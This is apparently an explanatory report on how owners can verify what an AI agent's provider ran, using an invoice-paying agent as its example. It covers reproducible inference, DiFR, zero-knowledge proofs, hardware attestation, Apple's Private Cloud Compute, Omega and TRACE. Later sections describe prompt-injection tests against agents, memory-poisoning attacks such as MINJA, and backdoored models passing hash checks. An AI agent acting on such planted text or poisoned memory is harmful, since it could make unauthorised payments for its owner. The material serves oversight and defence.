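| Full model input at each step | Hidden instructions, encrypted reasoning and compacted history can all change the answer | The provider; the owner has part of it |
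| Sampling settings and seed | The seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, so the same seed gives the same choices | The provider, unless it lets the owner set them |
| Tool results | The mailbox and the bank balance will have changed since | The provider, and the owner for tools it runs |
| Times | The agent may use the date to decide whether an invoice is due | The provider's record |
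| GPU type, driver and software libraries | They affect how the computer rounds numbers | The provider |

If the checker rebuilds the harness from its source code, the build process also has to produce exactly the same program each time.

### Replaying results or acting again

If the furniture maker ran Thursday's task again, the agent would pay the timber merchant a second time. A replay avoids this by returning the saved result whenever the model calls a tool. When the model calls the payment tool to send £3,150, the replay program returns "payment accepted" and no money moves.

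A replay tests the model and the harness but reuses the recorded tool results without checking them. If someone put a false bank reply in the record, the replay will use it too. EigenAI's requests can include a hash that covers tool outputs mentioned in the prompt, but Alves and colleagues leave signed logs of an agent's outside calls to future work.

The replay can also diverge from the recorded run. Suppose the agent opened the accounts file on Thursday, but in the replay it first asks the bank for a balance. There is no saved balance to return. A checker can avoid this problem by testing each step separately. For step 7, the checker gives the model the recorded history of steps 1 to 6 and compares its choice with the recorded one. For step 8, the checker gives it the recorded history of steps 1 to 7, even if the model chose differently when tested on step 7.

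### Why identical requests get different answers

A model can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, where it always picks the token with the highest score rather than sampling at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different outputs.

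The cause is rounding. Computers can't store most decimal fractions exactly, and they round again after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the common 64-bit format:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Language models usually run on numbers with fewer bits, which round more coarsely. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how grouping changes a sum in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 is 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) is 0, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

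A GPU computes each number inside a model by adding up a long list of products. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* (2026) that the way it divides this work depends on the size of the batch of customers' requests. It may add a whole list from start to finish. With a small batch, that can leave parts of the chip idle, so it may instead split the list into pieces, add up the pieces at the same time and then combine the subtotals. Both methods are mathematically correct, but they round at different points, so the invoice agent's answer can depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

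Rounding differences usually don't change which token the model picks, because the leading token is far enough ahead. But suppose a model reading a smudged digit scores "3" at 12.41 and "8" at 12.40. A rounding difference of 0.02 could reverse their order, and the model would then write the rest of its output with the wrong digit in its context.

Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, first one at a time and then again under a load of six requests per second. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most answers diverged almost immediately.

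An honest provider can therefore fail a simple comparison of answers. Three systems deal with this in different ways:

| | EigenAI | LLM-42 | DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does about rounding differences | Prevents them | Corrects them while the model is answering | Measures them afterwards |
| Cost to the provider | Responses take about 1.8% longer | A checking pass, plus up to 11% of tokens computed again | No extra computation |
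| What a checker compares | Every byte of the answer | Every token of the answer | The average size of the differences |

### EigenAI: the same bits every time

EigenAI requires everyone who runs or checks a request to use the same type of GPU, driver and software package. Its custom programs for multiplying matrices always add numbers in the same order. Random choices come from a recorded seed.

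In the company's own tests, two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs processed a set of 1,000 prompts, for 10,000 runs in all. The hash of the prompt, token scores and answer matched every time. The hashes still matched when the developers changed the batch size by up to 20%, but a public service's load may change far more than that between night and midday. Runs on an H100 never matched runs on the older A100, although the scores differed by only about one part in ten million. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the developers switched on error correction.

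Exact matching makes disputes simple to decide. The company that runs the model signs hashes of the request and the answer and publishes them with an encrypted copy. Anyone can then challenge the answer for a fixed period. If someone does, a committee repeats the computation in protected hardware, and the company loses its deposit if fewer than two thirds of the committee's votes confirm the answer.

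If G is what the company gains by cheating, S the deposit it would lose and p the chance of a challenge, its expected gain is

(1 − p)G − pS

This is negative when p is greater than G / (G + S). With a gain of £1,000 and a deposit of £99,000, challenging just over 1% of answers would make it negative. The calculation assumes that every challenge to a false answer succeeds, which depends on the committee. The design assumes that honest members hold at least two thirds of the deposits. Members with just over a third of the committee's votes could get an honest company punished.

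Hawkeye could relax the requirement that the checker use the same hardware as the provider. Badash and colleagues ran test calculations on Nvidia GPUs to work out the order in which the chips add numbers and how they round the results, then wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. The program exactly reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices for three generations of GPU and three number formats. The checker only has to know which GPU the provider used.

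Matrix multiplication is most of a model's work, but to repeat a whole answer, the checker also needs the order in which the provider's software combined the results, which may depend on the batch. Alves and colleagues report that existing methods for exactly repeatable computation on ordinary processors are 10 to 100 times slower than GPUs, so a checker would probably use them for a few disputed steps and not for a month of invoices.

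### LLM-42: repairing answers as the model writes them

Enforcing a fixed order of addition can slow a busy server. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, has a mode that does this. Gond and colleagues found that the mode cut throughput by 24% to 36% in their main tests. It also slows requests from customers who don't need repeatable output. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one request that needed repeatable output cut the whole server's throughput from 931 tokens per second to 415.

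LLM-42 lets the server work at normal speed and then checks the result:

1. The server writes a stretch of tokens, such as 32 or 64, in the usual way.
2. It recomputes the stretch in one pass. This pass always handles the same number of tokens, so the GPU always adds in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, substitutes the recomputed token there and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the stored intermediate values with those from the recomputation, and continues from there.

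The user receives only tokens that have passed the check. In the test with 11 requests, this method ran at 911 tokens per second. When every request needed repeatable output, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. All these tests used one model with 8 billion weights on H100 GPUs. EigenAI's overhead of 1.8% looks much lower, but we can't tell from these figures which method has less overhead because the two teams used different serving software and workloads.

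LLM-42 makes an answer repeatable, so someone with the weights and the same set-up can confirm it later. By itself, it gives an outsider no evidence, because the provider runs both the fast pass and the check. Customers switch it on for individual requests, which would tell a dishonest provider which answers somebody may check. The furniture maker should therefore switch it on for all of the agent's requests.

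### DiFR: how different is too different?

DiFR accepts small differences and asks whether rounding could explain them. It relies on how many serving programs choose tokens. They add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number. A checker who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers. The checker then runs a trusted copy of the model over the finished answer and computes, for each token,

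d = (highest total) − (total of the token the provider returned)

Suppose the checker's totals for the first digit of the amount are 2.30 for "3", 2.28 for "8" and −4.10 for "1". If the provider returned "3", d is 0. If it returned "8", d is 0.02, which rounding might explain. If it returned "1", d is 6.40, which rounding almost certainly can't explain. The checker limits the influence of extreme values, averages d over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest set-ups.

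Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. They measured detection with AUC, as in the TinyChange tests, and counted only results with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. DiFR detected weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, or six steps if the invoice agent writes 50 tokens per step. Detecting reduced precision in the model's stored intermediate values was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

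The seed makes it much harder to disguise a substitution. A simpler test measures only how probable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the trusted model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the compressed model's temperature until the average looked right. This didn't work against DiFR, because the provider has to match particular random choices, not just an average.

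DiFR was less reliable when the researchers counted several types of hardware as honest. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it couldn't reliably distinguish a sampling temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, though it could when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider. One ordinary serving program differed from the others by about as much as the reduced precision the researchers were trying to detect, so they left that program out of the main analysis. A customer and a provider would have to agree in advance on which programs count as honest.

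A slightly altered model usually produces the same tokens as the original, and in these tests it often matched more than 95% of them. DiFR is therefore much better for detecting a misconfigured service than for judging one short answer. A misread digit could still stand out if the trusted copy gives "3" a much higher probability than the "8" the provider returned.

A variant called Activation-DiFR needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The provider saves compressed samples of the model's internal values, and the checker compares them with its own. A match doesn't show that the model chose the text, because a provider could write an answer some other way, run it through the genuine model afterwards and save the right values.

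To support ordinary DiFR, a provider has to let customers set the seed and tell them how it chooses tokens. Checking takes fairly little compute, because a model can process a finished text about three to five times faster than it can write one. At temperature 0, customers of open models can use the method today without a seed, but this would not catch a provider that cheats only at other temperatures.

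### What can an owner do without the weights?

All of these checks, like API-TAIL, need the model's weights, and Karvonen and colleagues state that DiFR can't verify a provider that keeps its weights secret. Only the company, or someone it gives access to, can run the checks on a closed model. The company could use DiFR to catch its own faults, such as the bugs that went unnoticed at Anthropic for weeks in 2025, but an owner would have to trust the company's report.

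An owner can still run a step many times and count the outcomes. For the invoice with the credit note on page three, the furniture maker could set up a dummy payment tool and give the hosted model the whole invoice 100 times, then only the first page 100 times. If the model never overpaid with the whole invoice but overpaid 97 times with only the first page, missing pages would explain the original overpayment well. The test would not prove that the harness left those pages out that day, because it measures how missing pages affect the model's choices, not what the model read in the original run.

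The same method works for longer runs. The owner replays the record up to one event, changes that event and lets the agent continue with simulated tools. The owner also has to repeat the unchanged version the same number of times, or ordinary randomness could be mistaken for the effect of the change.

If the model never overpays in 100 runs with the full invoice, its true rate of overpaying could still be as high as about 3%. The provider may also have changed the model since the payment, in which case the results apply to the new model.

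### Proofs about a secret model

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. In principle, a provider could use one to prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights secret.

The main obstacle to proving a model's computation has been the time it takes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Many systems also prove a whole-number version of the model, while real services use floating-point numbers, so the proof system may be unable to confirm an honest service's answers.

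Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a paper dated November 2026, proposes checking random parts of the real floating-point computation. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The provider publishes a model ID. This is a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes data without revealing them. It covers the weights, their number formats, the hidden instructions, the rules for choosing tokens and the permitted rounding errors. A one-time proof shows that the provider formed the commitment correctly.
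2. The furniture maker sends its request with a fresh random number, so the provider can't reuse an old answer and its proof.
3. The provider runs the model and records the intermediate values.
4. Once the answer is complete, the provider commits to those values. A calculation based on this commitment then selects random parts of the computation and some of the generated tokens.
5. The provider proves that the selected parts are correct within the permitted rounding. Anyone with the model ID, the request, the answer and the proof can check this on an ordinary computer.

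The weights, hidden instructions, hidden reasoning and internal values stay secret. Song also aims to hide the architecture, but the current version reveals the model's rough dimensions.

The proof doesn't guarantee that every part of the computation was correct. By default, it guarantees only that less than half of it was wrong, and that fewer than half of the tokens broke the rules. If half of the computation were wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all missed the errors would be

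0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵

Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of succeeding. The system takes 315 samples, 105 each from processing the input, generating the answer and choosing tokens. Lowering the limit from one half to one tenth would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work per proof.

These limits suit detecting a cheaper model, which would affect nearly all of the computation, but they protect poorly against a small edit. Suppose the provider runs the genuine model and then changes one token in a 100-token answer, turning £3,150 into £8,150. The 105 token samples would miss that change about 35% of the time. A provider that can start again with a new commitment would need about three attempts on average to get a proof that passes. In another mode Song describes, an outsider supplies the randomness after the provider commits to the answer. This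 prevents retries, but the mode uses only 51 token samples, which would miss the change about 60% of the time. Song lists small changes to tokens among the things the system doesn't aim to prevent.

As with log-probability tracking, a provider that had used the smaller model from the start would still pass. The model ID is more useful for comparisons. An auditor could test the model and demand a proof with each test answer. If the proof for Thursday's invoice had the same ID, the furniture maker would know, within the limits above, that the same committed model had handled both the test and the invoice.

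For agents, the proof can show which tool result the model received, but not whether the result was true. The first version also excludes compaction and summaries of reasoning produced by other models.

Nobody has run FlashProve-Next at production scale. Song, an independent researcher, produced full proofs for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion weights. In the mode with outside randomness, proving one short answer took about 570 seconds on a powerful GPU, roughly 103 times as long as generating it. Checking the proof took 11 seconds. At that rate, an agent run with 20 such answers would take more than three hours to prove. The version with 315 samples took over an hour to prove one answer on a smaller GPU.

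Song completed a proof for a model with 4 billion weights, but used only six samples, far too few for the stated security. The test on a model with 30 billion weights proved only one component and made the weights it used public. On the smallest model, the system rejected all 13 kinds of cheating and tampering that Song tried, but that test used 12 samples. No outside team has reported attacking the system, and Song hasn't finished the proof that the newest version keeps everything secret.

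Recording the intermediate values slowed a 4-billion-weight model by 1% to 13%, depending on the load. Song describes the serving software as unmodified, but one of its default settings led to rounding outside the permitted limits, so a provider would have to change it. To keep the computation needed for proofs about equal to that needed to run the model, Song suggests proving no more than 1% of answers, chosen at random after the provider has committed to them. The disputed invoice would then have at most a 1% chance of coming with a proof, unless the provider had kept the recorded values and agreed to prove that answer later.

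## Can hardware prove which software is running?

Some server chips can report within seconds which software they have loaded. This is far quicker than Song's proofs, but the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

This evidence comes from a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware protects so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter its contents. On recent servers it can hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so an administrator who looks at it from outside sees only scrambled data. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. Some Nvidia GPUs, including the H100, have a similar mode.

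### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is a statement signed by hardware that reports which software was loaded on a distant machine. Suppose the invoice agent's harness runs in a protected virtual machine and the furniture maker wants to know whether it is the declared version. The check works roughly like this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the first software it loads. This hash is called a measurement. Each layer of software then measures the next layer before starting it, until the harness is running.
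2. The furniture maker sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. The protected software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected area.
4. The chip signs a report with a key that only it holds:

   report = Sign(chip key; measurement, nonce, hash of the public key)

5. The furniture maker checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurement with the one published for the declared harness.
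6. If everything matches, the furniture maker uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends its invoice.

Without the nonce, the provider could save a report made while the right harness was running and show it again after switching to another version. The public key stops the provider from getting a genuine report from a properly configured machine and then processing the invoice on another one. The second machine can't read the invoice because it doesn't have the private key.

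One version of the harness in the invoice example passed on the whole invoice, and another cut it to the first page. If the first version's measurement is 9b2e and the second's is c417, a machine that loaded the second can't get its chip to sign a report containing 9b2e.

### What a matching measurement tells an outsider

The published measurement usually comes from the provider. If the provider had published c417 as the measurement of its declared harness, the check would pass, but the agent would still miss the credit note on page three. An outsider would learn that the provider runs the program it promised, but not what that program does.

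To find that out, the outsider needs the program itself. A provider can publish the finished program, which researchers can hash and take apart, but machine instructions are slow and difficult to read. It can also publish the source code, which is much easier to read, but the outsider then has to confirm that this code produced the program with the published measurement.

That requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code in the specified way gets the same program, byte for byte. Ordinary build tools often insert the date or a folder name, so two untampered builds of the same code can have different hashes. With a reproducible build, the timber merchant's expert could compile the code, compute the measurement and compare it with the chip's report. An owner can already read the source code of OpenAI's harness, but would need both a reproducible build and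 an attestation to connect that code with the program that ran on Thursday.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the service that runs the larger models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones and Macs. It comes close to an open verification procedure for a commercial AI service. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, describes the main steps:

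1. Apple enters the measurements of all the code in each production release in a transparency log.
2. It publishes the software images, the complete packages that the servers load, so that researchers can compare them with the log.
3. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the attestations of the available servers.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a listed release can decrypt it.

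The last step means the check happens on every request, before any data leaves the device in readable form. Apple could still list a harmful release, but the entry would be public and permanent.

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can use the company's research tools to download a release and run it in a virtual machine with only minor modifications. Researchers can also inspect the log, change the software and watch what happens. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can make a PCC server run code that the attestation doesn't cover, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that gives the attacker full control over what code runs.

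| Part | What outsiders can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | Download the images, compare them with the log and run them | Rebuild them from source code |
| Source code | Read certain security components, under a limited-use licence | Read the rest |
| Log | Check it for removed or altered entries | Examine a new release until Apple publishes its image |
| Model | Run demonstration models in the research tools | Test the production model through an official interface for outside software |
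| Servers | Read Apple's account of how it inspects them | Open one and look inside |

Apple promised to publish each image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or earlier if related software updates come out first. A release could therefore handle requests for weeks before researchers can examine it.

The strongest outside evidence comes from Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They point out that the builds are not reproducible and that the published programs lack symbols, the names programmers give to parts of their code, which make a program easier to analyze. They studied the software on the user's device, because even a perfect log is of little use if the device doesn't check it. The device did use Apple's published protocol, but deviated from it in how it handled the single-use tokens that let a server accept a request without learning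 who sent it.

Dittmar and colleagues also built their own program for talking to PCC and sent it more than 40,000 requests. The model stayed the same throughout their tests. They warn that some design choices could still accidentally expose private information. Apple responded by clarifying its documentation but did not change the protocol or its checks. The study shows that outsiders can find discrepancies in PCC, although doing so took specialists.

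### What the 2026 audit adds

A software measurement can't show whether someone has tampered with the server itself. Apple therefore inspects its servers before giving them certificates, and a user's device won't send data to a server without a valid certificate. Outsiders can't watch the inspections, so an auditor's evidence is useful.

EY examined Apple's controls over it and concluded that they were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. EY published its conclusions in June 2026 in a SOC 3 report, a short audit report on a company's controls. Before a server gets a certificate, it must pass five checks, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part.

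In the report, EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. Some PCC servers are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, whose physical security EY did not test. The report is meant for Apple's management, members of its security research device programme and its business customers, and it opens with a notice that other readers should not rely on it. It would be much less useful to a merchant's lawyer than the transparency log.

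The audited period also ended before Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple explains in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (8 June 2026) that it will use Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip there for its most demanding tasks, including those in which a model uses tools. Apple keeps an append-only list of the Google machines in the service. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built open-source software for the layer beneath the virtual machines, so outsiders can inspect it too. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

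### Why PCC wouldn't settle a dispute about an agent

Apple designed PCC to protect requests, and some of the features that do this would make an agent harder to investigate. The servers delete a user's data after answering. They have no general-purpose log, and only approved records and measurements can leave the machine. Apple also tries to prevent anyone from linking a request to a particular person.

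If the invoice agent ran on PCC, the furniture maker's device could confirm that a listed release was about to read the invoice. A week later, the server would have no record of what the model read or how it answered, so the device would have to save the request, the answer and the attestation itself. PCC therefore provides good evidence for claim 4, that the declared software ran, but it doesn't keep the action record that claims 1 and 2 are about.

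### How Omega attests an agent

Omega, a research system by Bodea and colleagues, keeps a record. It runs agents in a protected virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP hardware and their models on an Nvidia H100 GPU in its protected mode. Starting a separate protected virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, so Omega runs many agents in one virtual machine and separates them from each other.

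An ordinary attestation would describe this virtual machine as a whole. Omega instead builds up the evidence in layers:

1. The owner sends a nonce and gets back a report on the platform. It includes a hash of the GPU's own attestation, which ties the two chips together.
2. The owner sends a request with a second nonce and a policy, which is a list of rules for what the agent may do.
3. Omega hashes the agent's code, the model's weights and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust the model for a task). It can reuse these hashes for later requests.
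4. When the agent has finished, Omega hashes the input, the policy and the result. It returns a report that combines them with the earlier hashes.

The hardware's report links one result to one model, which none of the black-box tests can do. If a smaller model had misread the £3,150 invoice as £8,150, the report for that payment would contain the smaller model's hash. The furniture maker would still need to compare that hash with a trustworthy hash of the model it had paid for.

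Bodea and colleagues also want Omega to attest outside tools, which they list as the defence against tools with malicious descriptions and impostor tool servers. However, they don't include tools in their list of the parts an owner can verify through the attestation protocol. A tool's operator would have to run it on suitable hardware and publish a measurement, and a bank is unlikely to do that for its payment system.

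Omega's record of outside actions is more useful for the invoice agent. The agents have no network access of their own. When an agent calls a tool, a separate program checks the request against the policy, logs it and passes it on. If the agent's own code requested the same payment twice, both requests would appear in the log, and a rule that allowed only one payment would block the second. Omega returns the relevant part of the log with each result, and the attestation lets the owner confirm that a genuine copy of Omega wrote it.

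### How well does Omega work?

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. After that, hashing the input and output added about 0.2 seconds to a request. A furniture maker could easily tolerate this delay when paying a supplier.

On a set of web tasks, Omega took on average 7% longer per step than ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than containers, which are lighter and less isolated. These figures leave out the time spent on measurements. The claim in the paper's introduction that Omega "matches" the performance of unprotected systems is hard to reconcile with the 36% figure. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than a setup that gives each agent its own protected virtual machine.

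The prototype also lacked two of the design's main protections: the hardware privilege levels that should separate the agents from the software that supervises them, and the step-by-step measurement at startup. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between privilege levels would slow an agent by no more than 0.03%, but nobody has shown that the finished system would withstand an attacker.

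Bodea and colleagues tested the policy rules against five kinds of attack, which used hostile text to try to make the agent do something its owner didn't want. The attacks worked in about 98% of attempts without the rules and in none with them, although for one kind Omega relied on the user to refuse. They wrote both the attacks and the rules, so real attackers may do better. After the rules blocked a bad action, the agent also didn't always go on to take the right one. With the best of three models, the agent made the correct tool call in 99% of ordinary cases and 81% of cases with hostile text and the rules switched on.

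They also checked the attestation protocol with Tamarin, an automated proof tool. Tamarin proved that if a report passes the owner's checks, a genuine copy of Omega computed the result, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that AMD's and Nvidia's attestation works correctly. Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, side-channel attacks (which work out secrets from signs such as timing or memory traffic) and attempts to make the service unavailable. It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as it should after Omega has measured it.

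A model's hash can't show that the model is safe, either. Bodea and colleagues name model attestation as their defence against a backdoor hidden by the model's developer. Attestation would detect a swapped model, but a model that had a backdoor from the beginning would pass every check because its hash would stay the same.

### What is in a TRACE record?

An owner who uses several providers would want all the providers' attestations in one format. *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a draft specification, puts the evidence about an agent's run into a single signed record that anyone can check without contacting its issuer. It supports AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, Nvidia's H100 and a platform from OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor.

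The sample record describes a payments agent. The last column below follows from how attestation works. A chip can report only on software loaded by the chip itself or by software it has measured.

| Field | Content in the sample | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | The chip |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a hash of its weights | The protected software, if it loaded the weights itself |
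| Policy | A hash of the rules, and a note that they were enforced | The protected software |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | The protected software |
| Build | A hash and the name of the build service | The build service |
| Appraisal | A positive verdict on the attestation | An outside verifier |

The record also contains a label for the data's sensitivity and a link to a public log entry. It includes only a hash of the tool calls, so a court would need the full transcript to see which account the agent paid.

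The sample's issue time works out to 23 June 2025, but its log link is dated 23 June 2026, which is probably just a mistake in the example.

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced on 25 August that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to it. The foundation names AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi as the developers. But the Technology Innovation Institute (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators. AMD and Intel make the chips whose signatures a TRACE record depends on.

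The foundation has promised neutral governance, so that no single company decides what counts as proof, but it is less clear who will host the technical work. The foundation announced that the Coalition for Secure AI would, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later corrected its article to say that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

In June the project described TRACE as a preview that might still change in incompatible ways. Its software had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this isn't a count of users. TRACE could make attestations easier to compare, but a provider still has to run its agents on suitable hardware and issue the records.

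### Forged attestations

All of these systems depend on the keys inside the chips staying secret. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October on an attack called TEE.fail that can extract these keys. The researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

According to SC Media, the attack exploits the deterministic encryption that Intel and AMD use for memory. The same data in the same place always looks the same after encryption, so an attacker can spot repeated values and use them to work out secrets. The researchers extracted attestation keys from machines with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including some that were fully updated. They also used stolen keys to get around Nvidia's protections and run AI workloads outside any protected area.

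Someone with a stolen key can compute the signature in step 4 with any measurement they like. A provider with such a key could use an unprotected machine to run the harness that cuts off invoices, then sign a report containing 9b2e, the furniture maker's fresh nonce and a public key of its own, and the check would pass.

*TEE.fail*, the attack's page at Georgia Tech, explains that people use trusted execution environments so that they need to trust remote servers less. SecurityWeek notes that an attacker needs physical access to the machine. This rules out remote attackers, but a cloud company has physical access to every server in its buildings. If the checker accepts reports from any genuine chip, a provider that rents its servers might not need physical access to them, because it could buy a server of the same type and extract the key from that.

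SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue fixes, so owners need other protection. A checker can refuse reports from any machine that isn't listed and in a known building, and Apple's register of its Google Cloud hardware is a step towards this. Requiring attestation from two vendors should also help, because a key stolen from an Intel processor can't be used to forge a signature from Google's Titan chip. Both measures depend on how well the data centre guards its servers. In the buildings Apple shares, EY left that part of PCC's security to other companies.

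The chip maker could also make a mistake, or sign something false on purpose. According to a timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk, Google found a flaw in February 2025 in how AMD processors checked the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip. The flaw let an attacker load malicious microcode on a machine with SEV-SNP. The timeline also lists CacheWarp, a software-only attack from 2023 that defeated SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. An owner has no practical way to examine a processor for such flaws, and usually has to wait for other people to find them.

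Despite these attacks, attestation makes cheating much harder. Without it, a provider can replace a harness by changing a setting, and a bug can do the same by accident. Attestation makes an accidental switch fail the check, and anyone who wants to switch the harness deliberately has to break into the hardware or find a flaw in it. This protects well against mistakes and most intruders, but less well against a provider with a lot to gain from a single false record.

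### A model outside the protected area

Many owners will want to use a protected harness with a commercial model that runs elsewhere. Suppose the furniture maker rents a protected virtual machine, runs its own harness in it and calls Claude through Anthropic's API. The chip can attest the harness and the request it sends, but it can't measure the weights on Anthropic's servers, so the owner still has to trust Anthropic about which model replied.

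The same applies to the sample TRACE record, which gives a hash for the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the model ran outside the attested machine, the company hosting it would have to supply that hash, and the chip's signature would show only that the protected software had passed the hash on. Anthropic could fix this by running the model on attested hardware and publishing a hash of the weights.

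### Data that change after launch

A launch measurement describes software at the moment it is loaded. If an attacker later takes over the running program through a bug, the measurement stays the same. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has released a draft framework for continuous remote attestation, which would repeat the checks while a system runs. Repeated checks would catch more changes, but only to the parts that the system measures again.

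Agents have a more ordinary version of this problem, because they are supposed to change as they work. They receive new instructions, read new invoices and update their memory. On Monday, the bookkeeper entered the merchant's new bank account. By Thursday, the provider had restored Sunday's accounts file from a backup, which removed the new account. The invoice agent's harness would have the same measurement, 9b2e, on both days.

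Omega hashes each request's input and result, and numbers the entries in an agent's long-term memory to detect rollback. The sample TRACE record has no separate field for memory. If the agent read the accounts file through a tool, the transcript's hash would cover the account number it found there. The record would then help show that the agent had read the old number on Thursday, but not that the bookkeeper had replaced it on Monday.

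## Can an owner detect a change to the agent's memory and other state?

To prove that the accounts file was out of date on Thursday, the furniture maker needs a record of its latest version that a restored backup can't overwrite. A hash or signature stored next to the file doesn't help, because the backup restores it along with the file.

### Four kinds of unwanted change

An agent's state can go wrong in four ways, and they call for different checks:

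- Someone edits the state outside the agent's normal operation. An intruder with access to the storage might replace the merchant's account number directly, without using the agent or the owner's console.
- Someone rolls the state back to an older version, as the provider did by restoring Sunday's backup.
- The state forks, so that different parties see different histories. The bookkeeper's console could show the account number she entered on Monday while the agent works from a copy that never received it.
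- The agent writes a harmful entry itself after reading hostile text. An email might persuade it to save a false account number with its ordinary memory tool.

Direct edits and harmful entries are both forms of memory poisoning, the planting of false or malicious content in an agent's memory. *ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on ElizaOS, software for cryptocurrency agents, in which changes to stored conversations led to unauthorised financial actions. It also cites MINJA, an attack that poisoned agents' memories using only normal queries.

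| Change | Does a hash stored with the file reveal it? | Does a signature reveal it? | Does an outside record of the latest version reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside edit | Only if the editor doesn't replace the hash too | Yes, unless the editor has the signing key | Yes |
| Rollback | No | No | Yes |
| Fork | No | No, if both versions have genuine signatures | Yes, if everyone checks against the same record |
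| Harmful entry by the agent | No | Only if a person has to sign each change | It can show when the entry appeared, but not that it is harmful |

The last row depends on who signs. If the bookkeeper has to sign every change to the accounts file, an entry she never saw will lack her signature. But many systems sign changes automatically, whether or not the account number is right.

### Why an old version passes every signature check

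Suppose the bookkeeper signs each version of the accounts file. Version 1, from Sunday, approves the merchant's account ending in 4471. Version 2, from Monday, revokes that account and approves one ending in 9026. This example uses shortened, made-up hashes, 3f8a for Version 1 and b61e for Version 2.

On Wednesday the provider restores version 1. A checker computes the file's hash, 3f8a, which matches the stored hash. The signature is also valid, because the bookkeeper did sign version 1. The revocation was only in version 2, which is gone.

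Adding a date or version number to the signed file doesn't by itself show whether the file is current. An accounts file may stay the same for months, so a file dated Sunday could still be the latest on Thursday. To detect an old copy, the checker needs to know that a newer version exists.

If a record outside the restored storage lists the latest version as (2, b61e), the comparison fails because the restored file gives (1, 3f8a). The checker also has to be sure that the record's answer is current, since someone could replay Sunday's answer together with Sunday's file. A fresh random number in each query prevents this, as it does in remote attestation.

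### How ElephantAgent checks an agent's state

Jin and colleagues' system, ElephantAgent, makes such a comparison before every query. They call the property it enforces contextual state continuity, and define it by imagining an ideal version of the same agent on a machine that nobody can tamper with. The ideal agent starts from a state C₀ that the user has approved and handles the queries in order, producing states C₁, C₂ and so on. A real agent has continuity if, after completing t queries, it receives exactly the state Cₜ for the next one. If the system can't provide that state, it has to stop.

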